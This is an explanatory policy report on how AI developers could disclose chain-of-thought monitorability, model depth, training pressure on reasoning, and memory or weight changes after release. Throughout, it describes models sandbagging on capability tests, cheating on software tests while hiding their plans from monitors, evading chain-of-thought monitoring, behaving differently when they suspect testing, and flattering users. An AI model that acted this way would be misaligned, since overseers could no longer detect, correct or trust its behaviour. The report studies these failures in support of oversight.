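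Both versions of depth also measure only a model's capacity for sequential computation, not how it uses that capacity. They leave out parallel computation, and a transformer does a vast amount of that in each pass. No depth figure would show whether better training had taught a model to do more with the same layers, which is one of Pachocki's explanations for the decline in monitorability.

### Testing what a model can do without writing

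No-CoT (no chain-of-thought) tests show how much of its capacity for hidden reasoning a model uses. The tester gives the model problems with estimated human solving times and makes it answer immediately, without written working. The usual summary is a time horizon, which is the human solving time of problems the model gets right half the time. It measures the difficulty of the problems, not how long the model takes, which may be a second or two.

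UK AISI has tracked the properties that monitoring depends on while testing frontier models before their release. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the tests without written reasoning (no-CoT), Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best previously tested model.

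*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, an independent online analysis from September, found a similar result for Astra but shows how uncertain such estimates are. It used 31 short-answer tests from an earlier study, on which GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes. The testers could not switch off Astra's written reasoning, so they set the model to low effort, instructed it to answer at once, and confirmed that it had used no reasoning tokens.

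*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The standard calculation failed because Astra did so well on the easier tests. It gave 2.5 hours, with a margin of error that extended far beyond the longest problems. To get a more believable estimate, the testers added ten imaginary tests with problems of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which gave about 19 minutes. When they instead removed the tests on which its performance hardly varied, they got 9 minutes. A reader asked what justified the imaginary failures, and a co-author defended them as reasonable but conceded that the approach was "not super principled".

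A single horizon also leaves out a lot of variation. Astra's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, was 92 per cent, up from 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. But it solved only 31 per cent of the sudoku problems, barely more than its predecessor. On the tests that still gave usable results, its horizons ranged from 15 seconds to more than two hours. If the model has to be right 80 per cent of the time instead of half, its estimated overall horizon drops from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half. UK AISI's figure covers only mathematics, so it may not show how far ahead Astra could plan something harmful without writing it down.

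Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. Adding a meaningless string of 500 numbers to each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, apparently because it let the model do more computation. A company that wanted a low figure could get one by putting little effort into the test. A model could also produce a low figure by recognising the test and underperforming on purpose.

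Like any test result, a no-CoT score is available only after at least some training, and it doesn't show what caused a change. Outsiders could still learn a good deal from it if developers reported depth as well. If depth doubled between two models and no-CoT scores barely moved, the new design would allow more hidden reasoning than the model yet does. Something other than depth, probably training, would have to explain a jump in scores between two models of the same depth.

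### The September 2026 proposal

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed a way for companies to report all this, covering the architecture, the evidence about monitorability, and the company's own policy.

To report on architecture, a company would work with an outside evaluator to publish the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across its near-frontier models. These are general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that match the best public models of six months earlier, so specialised image generators would not count. Ideally, the figures would include the greatest depth among models in more than trivial use and the depth of the models employees use most.

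Covering prototypes matters because a company may use a new architecture internally for months, possibly for much of its research, before the public hears of it. A rule that applied only to released models would reveal the change only after the company had committed to it. The six-month threshold exempts small experiments, so researchers could try almost anything at modest scale without disclosing it. The threshold also rises with the state of the art, so a model that must be reported this year may not have to be next year.

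Companies would state depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, and publish the method. For example, a developer might report that its deepest model in regular use has three times the depth of Gemma 3 27B. A company can lower an upper bound on depth by finding a shallower circuit, without changing the model. To address this, Redwood Research would require the company to apply the same method to the public model, so that the reductions largely cancel out. Pachocki's statement about Astra took this form, but he used a reference model whose depth OpenAI has never disclosed.

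If a company reported depth only as a multiple, such as "three times Gemma", a competitor couldn't tell whether the model has many layers or a few that loop. The evaluator could verify the figure through interviews, without seeing the design. But the multiple also wouldn't show whether the company could easily increase the depth, which was Greenblatt's question. For models that can vary the number of passes, Redwood Research says in the November paper that it would also be informative to report the greatest depth at which the model still works well. For the invented looped model, a company would then report 120 layers in normal use, and also 840 (40 + 800) if the model still performed well with 40 passes.

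Depth is a less useful measure of communication between agents. If one agent passes its internal numbers to another, the two may share a lot of information that nobody can read while adding only a little to the longest chain. The proposal therefore includes a separate question about such exchanges.

As an alternative or supplement, companies could report how much a new design raises no-CoT capability compared with general capability. The proposal suggests scoring models twice on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, once with written reasoning and once without. Suppose past models gained about one point without written reasoning for every point they gained overall. A new architecture that added six points without written reasoning and only two overall would stand out, even if the company revealed nothing about its layers. This method would catch changes in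 training as well as in design, but it has all the difficulties of no-CoT testing.

Under the second part of the proposal, companies would publish what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, and give outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check whether the company had described its evidence accurately, run their own experiments and report publicly, leaving out trade secrets where necessary. Redwood Research gives every six months as an example of how often these reviews could happen, with a possible extra review whenever a new method produces a near-frontier model of significantly greater depth. It asks only for "regular" reports of the depth figures, and doesn't say how large an increase in depth would be significant. A binding rule would need to set numbers for both the reporting interval and the size of the increase.

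Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that could allow much more latent reasoning, along with any changes to that policy. The policy would explain how the company identifies such architectures, what evidence would persuade it that one can be monitored safely, and how it weighs performance against monitorability in its research. Companies would also report roughly how much they are investing in these designs, for example as a share of their research computing and staff. Depth and no-CoT scores can be measured only once a model exists, whereas a rising share of investment would be visible well before then.

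## What can be reported about a model's written reasoning?

A developer can state precisely whether the system that rewarded a model during training could read its chain of thought. Outside researchers have long wanted this information, which affects how far anyone should trust the text. Developers can also report test results, which are more familiar but harder to interpret. Examples include how readable the reasoning is and how often a monitor catches bad behaviour by reading it.

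### Why rewarding the text can make it misleading

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program, such as a set of software tests, or another model that judges quality. Training then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. The chain of thought is part of each attempt, so training changes it too, even if the grader scores only the final answer.

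In an invented case, a model makes 100 attempts at a hard programming task. It solves the task honestly in 10, fails in 70, and cheats to pass the tests in 20. In 15 of those 20, it writes down its plan. A grader that checks only whether the tests pass rewards 30 attempts, two-thirds of them cheats. Rewarding cheats is bad training, but the model gains nothing by leaving its plans out of the text, and a monitor that reads the text can find most of the cheating.

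The developer then stops rewarding any attempt whose reasoning mentions cheating. The grader now rewards 15 attempts, the 10 honest ones and the five silent cheats. Cheats are now only a third of the rewarded attempts, but silent cheating still earns the full reward, so it can become more common as training continues, and the developer can no longer find it by reading the reasoning. Rewarding attractive text carries a similar risk. If a grader scores reasoning higher when it sounds careful, the model learns to sound careful, whether or not the answer was worked out carefully.

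Guan, Wang and colleagues deliberately put this kind of pressure on the reasoning of some simple models, and their tests detected the damage. They report this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on the evaluations that OpenAI introduced in December 2025.

Training on the text does not always do harm, however. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that was informative about their own final output. No monitor took part in the training, so the models were not learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, one of them through training against a monitor. These were experimental test cases, and the result may not carry over to a frontier model. Still, a disclosure that a grader read the chain of thought is hard to interpret unless the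 developer also discloses what the grader rewarded.

### What developers have disclosed about training

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three incidents, drawn from Anthropic's own reports. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have had no clear policy on whether to keep the reasoning away from its graders. With Opus 4.6, a technical error exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01 per cent of training samples, mostly near the end of training. A separate, much larger error affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and in Mythos Preview it exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. Anthropic traced this error to office work, tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks.

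Redwood argues that the larger error should have been easy to find, though it doesn't recount how Anthropic discovered either one. Someone who inspected 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received would probably have noticed it. If 8 per cent of samples contain the reasoning, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error, at a rate of 0.01 per cent, would be much harder to find, since an inspector would need roughly 30,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once.

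An automated check could cover far more cases. Redwood suggests changing only the chain of thought in recorded attempts and rerunning the grader. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader is using the text. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work and building a process to prevent it a couple of weeks, but it describes its account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

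Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's process. It thinks Anthropic should have reworked its procedures when it found an earlier technical error of this kind in Opus 4.6. Redwood also credits Anthropic for reporting the incidents and acknowledges that the company relies little on readable reasoning when it argues that its models are safe.

Exposing the chain of thought to a grader doesn't prove that the reasoning changed, because the grader may ignore it. The percentage of episodes exposed also doesn't show how strongly the text affected the scores. The accidents may not be the main influence on Anthropic's models. In an appendix to Redwood's article, Greenblatt guesses that these models write down noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, chiefly because they don't distinguish sharply between thinking and answering. Rewards for good answers then shape the thinking too. If he is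 right, a company could keep the chain of thought from every grader and still train it indirectly, so a disclosure that covered only the graders' access would miss the larger effect.

Redwood Research cited OpenAI as the better example because it appeared to have kept its models' reasoning out of grading altogether. OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. But the company later disclosed that it too had accidentally graded them in several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, though not GPT-5.5. OpenAI's investigation found no clear loss of monitorability, but the company conceded that some effects might be too hard to measure. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

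These incidents show that a policy statement guarantees little. The wording of a developer's statement also matters. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5, OpenAI told it that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. That could be true even if a grader had read the reasoning for another purpose, such as checking its format. Anthropic's voluntary disclosures have also been inconsistent. It left the question out of the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, addressed it in the card for Haiku 4.5, and apparently left it out again for Opus 4.5.

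Some makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have given more detail. In its 2025 report on R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek says it rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in a consistent language. In a later stage, the grader for helpfulness assessed only the final answer, while the grader for harmlessness assessed the reasoning too. MiniMax, another Chinese company, trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily with a grader that turned out to favour length. The model learned to write longer reasoning for its own sake, and MiniMax had to keep correcting the grader. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 says the company removed examples with guesswork or incomprehensible text from the reasoning it used to start training, but doesn't make clear whether later graders assessed the chain of thought. Several other makers don't make this clear either.

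DeepSeek's account is the most useful model for a disclosure rule because it describes training stage by stage and distinguishes between graders. A developer could do the same for a frontier model and add the share of episodes in which a grader received the reasoning by mistake, when in training this happened, and how the company checked. Davies and Bearman leave training pressure out of their recommended indicators, arguing that outsiders often can't verify it and that companies regard their training methods as highly sensitive. The objection is reasonable for a public report but weaker for an evaluator working inside the company, who could run Redwood's check on the graders and publish only the result.

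### Four test results to report

In July 2026, Davies and Oliver Guest presented a paper at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They recommended giving outsiders access to chains of thought and reporting four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. Davies and Bearman kept all four in the longer version they published in November. For the July paper, Davies scored 21 candidates on qualities such as how much each reveals and how easily a developer could report it, and Guest reviewed the scores. They then asked about ten researchers whether the leading candidates' scores were reasonable. The ranking is therefore an informed judgement and could have come out somewhat differently.

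Naturalness is whether the reasoning is still in language that people can read. A second model, calibrated against human ratings, rates the reasoning's legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Plain sentences would score 4 even if the reasoning was wrong, while clipped fragments that use familiar words in unfamiliar senses would score much lower. In one incident report, OpenAI put plain-language interpretations beside extracts from its agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled without them.

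A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and it can fail to do so in several ways. The model may reach an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing tokens, even though the words have little to do with what it computes. Or it may encode information in its choice of words. Davies and Bearman recommend a set of tests because no single test covers all of these failures.

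In the best-known test, researchers insert a suggested answer, or hint, into a question, select the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are old, and the test may also be too strict. Exame cites later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

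Detection is measured by the proportion of harmful actions that get past the monitoring system, and uplift is how much the monitor improves when it can read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions. In a recent UK AISI simulation, a monitor based on GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of violations when it read records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 51 per cent when it also read the full chain of thought, so the uplift was minus 32 percentage points. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card, which reports the comparison, gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. UK AISI suggested that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. It could not readily test this with a competitor's model because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

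The November version of the audit covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Partial | Partial | Partial, with a scale like the proposed one |
| Faithfulness | Partial, with scores for unfaithful thinking | Partial | Partial, mostly in separate research papers |
| Detection | Partial, on several adversarial tests | Partial, with separate results for ordinary and adversarial conditions | Partial, on simulated software work and situations designed to tempt the model |
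| Uplift | Full, from a sabotage test with and without the reasoning | Full, with three levels of access for the monitor | Full, with three levels of access for the monitor |

All three also received a partial mark for giving outsiders access to the reasoning and relevant details of the architecture. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the whole set is feasible, because at least one developer has reported each indicator. That is a generous reading of their table, in which uplift is the only indicator that any developer reports in full. Even for uplift, their definition calls for three levels of access and a range of threats, while the Anthropic results they cite compare two levels on one test. The audit is better evidence that companies can measure these indicators than that they will report them to a common standard.

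### How OpenAI tests monitorability

Guan and colleagues point out that a tester must know the right answer to score a monitor, but often cannot directly observe whether something influenced a model. Their suite uses three kinds of test to get around this problem.

In an intervention test, the model does the same task with and without a change to its instructions. One such change adds a warning that the model will not be deployed if it is found to have advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If the model gives more wrong answers after the warning, the warning must have caused the increase, and the monitor should find evidence of this in the reasoning. In one case the model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

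A process test uses problems with only a few known routes to the right answer. If a mathematics problem requires a particular theorem and the model solves it, the monitor looks for signs that the model used that theorem. An outcome-property test relies on a result that reveals the model's behaviour. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the software tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model decided to do so.

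The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 95 per cent scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while random guessing scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues chose this formula because models misbehave at different rates. A monitor that is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds of case scores 0.98 however rare the behaviour is. Under F1, a common alternative, its score would be 0.99 if half of the cases were real but only about 0.17 if one in a thousand was, so a company with a better-behaved model would appear to have a worse monitor.

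Results from late 2025 were fairly encouraging. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used then. Researchers also found that a company could often replace a large model with a smaller one that reasoned for longer, and get similar ability with better monitorability at a higher running cost. Any report should include the reasoning effort setting, because the same model can score well at one setting and badly at another.

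OpenAI released most of the test data in April 2026 but withheld some tests that depend on private or restricted material. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also corrected a flaw in the original analysis. One test had shown monitorability falling late in a training run, but by then the model was hardly ever underperforming on purpose, and the calculation counted random wrong answers as deliberate. Under the new method, too few valid cases remained to report any score from about step 600. A reader who had only the headline figure could easily have mistaken the apparent fall for a warning sign, which is a good reason to require developers to report the number of cases and the rules for excluding them.

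OpenAI disagrees with Davies and Bearman about faithfulness. A model multiplying long numbers may omit the step 2 × 2 = 4, which makes its written reasoning incomplete, but a monitor that can do the same step can still follow it. Guan and colleagues therefore argue that complete faithfulness is unnecessary, and that it may be impossible to measure. They focus on whether a monitor can identify the behaviour in question. This makes monitorability the more practical score for a disclosure rule, although faithfulness tests could still reveal a problem that a monitoring test missed.

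### The controllability benchmark

OpenAI began reporting chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The benchmark, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the chain of thought.

At first, models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 2.7 per cent of the time, compared with 61.9 per cent for its final answers. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a case in which GPT-5.2 was supposed to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had already used it, and then used it four more times. Larger models followed such instructions more often, but reinforcement learning reduced the rate by more than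 a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised it by at most four percentage points.

Those findings suggested that ordinary training would limit the problem, but six months later Astra scored far higher than its predecessors, and its controllability had risen during reinforcement learning. Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found a slight increase from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon was no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro for reasoning of similar length.

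A high score shows what a model can do on request, but the model may never use that ability to hide anything. Inc. Russia, writing about OpenAI's later research, notes that in some tests the more controllable models were no better at evading monitors. The score is therefore most useful as an early warning, read alongside direct tests of monitoring. In November, the blogger thezvi quoted one such result from OpenAI in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

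### Which training facts matter most?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, examines which parts of a model's development make it harder to monitor, a question the Astra system card had left open. It uses two indirect measures, controllability and no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining had more no-CoT capability, and some architecture changes also increased it. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

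The finding about architecture complicates what OpenAI staff said in September, when Korbak, who also co-wrote the November study, attributed Astra's whole decline to greater intelligence. The two claims could both be true, since a change that helps some models reason silently need not have caused Astra's decline. But OpenAI can no longer treat architecture as irrelevant in general, which strengthens the case for disclosing it. The study also comes from a company analysing its own models, and outsiders would need access to those models or their training to repeat it.

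For pretraining, a developer could report how well the base model (the model before any further training) predicts a standard set of texts. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. Perplexity varies with the texts and with how the software splits them into tokens, so developers would have to agree on both. For reinforcement learning, the most useful disclosure would be the controllability scores before and after that training, because a single score for the finished model doesn't show when the score changed.

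Model-generated data probably needs the most detail. The developer should report what share of the training text came from other models, whether it included chains of thought, which models wrote them, and how the developer filtered them. Redwood Research warns that a new model could partly inherit obscured reasoning if its developer used, as a starting point, reasoning from a model whose chain of thought had been exposed to graders. This could happen even if no grader ever read the new model's own chain of thought. A truthful answer about one training run could therefore give false reassurance, so a disclosure would have to cover the earlier models that supplied the data.

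### Why scores from different developers cannot yet be compared

A monitorability score depends on both the model under test and the monitor that reads its output. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor knows no French. The score would be low, and a monitor that knew French would raise it without any change to the model. If Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own monitor, a ten-point difference between their scores could come from the models or the monitors.

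Test conditions differ too. Some tests tell the model to hide its behaviour and others don't. Even OpenAI's own controllability figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking and Astra are not directly comparable, because the first is for chains of 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens in English) and the second is for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Longer chains are harder to control.

Published numbers for a single benchmark can also conflict. The Decoder puts the highest score in the original CoT-Control study at 36.1 per cent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, puts it at about 15.4 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ICML abstract of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* gives 5 per cent instead of 2.7. Between versions, the researchers may have changed the mix of tasks or how they averaged the results. Without those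 details, a reader can't tell which figure to compare with a new model's.

Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI looked for written signs of this suspicion in six models. Depending on the model, the signs appeared in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. The same test could therefore predict ordinary behaviour better for one developer's model than for another's.

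Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests, partly because companies might train towards them and partly because better methods keep appearing. As a result, each company can satisfy the recommendation with results that can't be compared with other companies'. A rule could make comparison easier by requiring one shared test with a fixed monitor, fixed lengths of reasoning and a published scoring method, while letting developers add any other tests they think more informative. The shared test would need replacing fairly often. Outsiders could run parts of it, much as a group led by Harry Mayne measured the faithfulness of 18 frontier models' explanations, but any test that depends on the raw chain of thought would still require the developer's cooperation.

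## What can be reported about memory and weight updates after release?

A monitorability score describes the weights and memory contents that were tested, and both can change after release. A developer can report these changes more exactly than it can report how readable a chain of thought is, because most of them are recorded. The developer knows what the system stores and for how long, when the weights changed, and what data was used to change them.

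### Text notes, internal numbers and weights

Suppose a user tells a coding assistant to write dates with the year first. The system could save a sentence about this in a file, or save some of the internal numbers that the model computed during the conversation. Or the developer could train the model on the conversation, changing its weights so that it is more likely to use that format. The assistant might behave identically the next day in all three cases. But if it had learned something harmful, an overseer's options would depend heavily on where it was stored.

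| Where the system keeps it | Inspect | Delete | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Read and search them | Remove a sentence or a file | Bring back an earlier copy |
| Stored internal numbers | See when the system wrote a record and how large it is, but not easily what it means | Remove a whole record, without knowing what else it held | Bring back an earlier copy, along with the weights that can use it |
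| Weights | Test the model's behaviour, or study its internals with immature tools | No reliable way to remove one learned pattern | Return to a saved version and lose everything learned since |

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe such systems in terms of inputs and state in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. Apart from chance, a frozen system's output depends only on the input, x. The output of a system that learns also depends on its state, z, which can include its memories and weights, and each interaction can change z. The same question may then get different answers on Monday and Friday, or for two customers. A report on memory and updates in effect describes what z contains and what can change it.

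Most memory in today's products is text. As *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* explains, the memory features in Claude and ChatGPT summarise past conversations into a profile of the user and insert that profile at the start of each new conversation. Coding agents load files of standing instructions each time they start work. Other systems search an external collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt.

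The software for such searches often indexes each passage as a list of internal numbers and looks for passages whose lists resemble that of the question. The model still receives the passage itself as words. Disclosure should depend on the form in which the memory reaches the model, so a developer shouldn't have to report this as unreadable memory.

### What investigators need besides readable text

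The investigation of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on readable records. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR also reviewed 1.2 million cache entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. Reading the messages and files alone, at one minute each, would take one person about 29 working weeks. AI agents helped with the analysis but repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were overconfident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data.

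A developer that reports only that its agents' memory is text leaves out much of what an investigator would need. The developer should also report the retention period in days and the share of messages it records. It should say whether it keeps earlier versions of notes that agents rewrite, because a file that agents can overwrite shows only its latest contents.

Developers could also report who can read the memory, such as the user, the developer's staff, outside evaluators and other agents. Access by other agents is worth reporting separately, because a harmful or mistaken note in a shared file can influence every agent that loads it.

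### Messages and memories that people cannot read

Agents could also pass information to each other without writing text. For example, one agent could receive part of another's KV cache, the numbers (called keys and values) that a transformer stores from earlier tokens. Redwood Research suggests that companies disclose whether their agents share caches this way.

This channel can carry far more information than text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A single list of 8,192 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 131,072 bits, more than 7,000 times as much. A model may use only a small part of that capacity, but someone who reads only the agents' written messages can't tell how much it uses.

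Developers save caches so that a model doesn't have to process the same long document twice. A saved cache need not be a concern if they also keep the document and the weights, since anyone with access to both can recompute it. But the entries for one word also reflect the words before it, so an agent that receives only part of another agent's cache may get information from passages it never received as text. Memories that a model writes directly as numbers are even harder to check, since there may be no original text to compare them with.

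A disclosure form could separate these cases by asking whether the developer can regenerate the stored numbers from text it has kept. A developer that can't should report how much data an agent stores or sends in this form, for example in megabytes per task, and which other agents receive it. It should also keep the weights that produced the numbers. Another version of the model may represent the same ideas differently, so an investigator without those weights could learn little from the numbers.

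Redwood Research also suggests calculating opaque serial depth for a group of communicating agents instead of one model at a time. That would catch a long chain of hidden reasoning spread across several agents, although the direct questions about memory and messages would still be needed.

Some internal numbers may be fairly easy to interpret, as experiments showed for DiffusionGemma. A developer with similar evidence about its agents' memory could report that evidence along with the fact that the memory isn't text.

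### How likely is it that memory will move out of text?

UK AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) gives the fullest account of what overseers would lose. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature. They treat memory as one of five sources of information for oversight, along with behaviour, chains of thought, activity inside the model and training for honesty, and warn that changes in how systems remember and learn could undermine oversight.

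In an online summary of the report, Taylor recommends that developers keep memory in text where possible and keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. He also wants them to name the properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether those properties will last. For instance, a company that relied on readable memory would have to say whether it expected its next system to have readable memory too. Otherwise, safety arguments could "silently expire". In his personal comments, he lists incident response, logging and reproducibility among neglected research areas.

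The report's findings on memory are forecasts about designs that developers may adopt. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become dominant, and Taylor notes that not all of them necessarily endorse the recommendations. The report finds that tools for examining a model's internal numbers are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere, so if memory moves into numbers, overseers can't count on translating it back into text.

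Companies have good commercial reasons to want models that learn after release. A frozen coding assistant has no knowledge of software released after its training, and it can repeat a mistake however often a user corrects it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning, in which a model keeps building on its existing knowledge, to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The main technical obstacle is that new training can overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models.

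Some people who are optimistic about current training methods also argue that weight updates won't be needed, according to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They argue that new employees may need six months to become productive, but a model that could take in six months of work as text could learn the job without any change to its weights. Customers may also prefer fixed weights. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, company architect Gabe Goodhart says that modern AI relies on fixed weights to build trust, because people expect a system that worked yesterday to work today.

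Regulators can write a disclosure rule without predicting how AI systems will mainly learn after release. If systems learn mainly from longer and longer texts, retention and access will be the most useful facts to report. If they learn by changing their weights, overseers will mostly need to know about the updates.

### Named releases and silent changes

Most developers still release weight updates as new versions with their own names, as OpenAI did when it moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a label such as GPT-4-0613 lets everyone identify exactly which model a test result applies to.

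A developer can also change a model's weights without changing its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-documented case. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and over the following year OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

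OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers. The model's memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread. A test with an empty memory could have missed those cases.

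The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. OpenAI hadn't announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had included too little detail in its release notes.

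By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing text instructions the model receives before each conversation), which quickly removed much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous weights, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back before paying customers did. For part of that time, two people using "GPT-4o" could have been talking to different models.

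The public learned about the new reward and the missing test on 2 May, a week after the rollout. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce future updates to the models in ChatGPT, subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations. The promise came from one company and covered only ChatGPT. To check whether OpenAI had kept it, outsiders would need some way of detecting unannounced changes.

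### Separate weights for each customer

Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of data, can give a customer its own version of a model. There is less public evidence about these customer versions than about the GPT-4o update. In January 2026, Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for specialised models, announced a service that uses a customer's live data for further training. In its example of a support assistant, the model learns which wording to prefer from staff edits to its suggested replies, and a ticket that a customer reopens counts as a failure. The service tests each update on recent real traffic before release. The announcement is marketing material that names no customers and gives no results, so it shows that the service is on sale but not how well it works.

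Training for one purpose can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on specific bad behaviours made models behave badly in much broader contexts. In another case, rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it more likely to mention goblins. These were one-off rounds of training, but Pacchiardi and colleagues think similar failures are plausible in systems that learn continuously. A developer that has tested its shared model therefore can't assume the results hold for every customer's version.

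A developer should report how many different sets of weights are in use, whether one customer's data can affect another customer's model, and who tests the separate versions. A regulator ought to know if the developer leaves that testing to its customers.

### Learning from live use

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains some of its models on users' actions within hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes this process for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next one. By contrast, Jain writes, most other providers release a named model every few months.

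Tab's training rewards the model when a user accepts a suggestion and penalises it when the user ignores one. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

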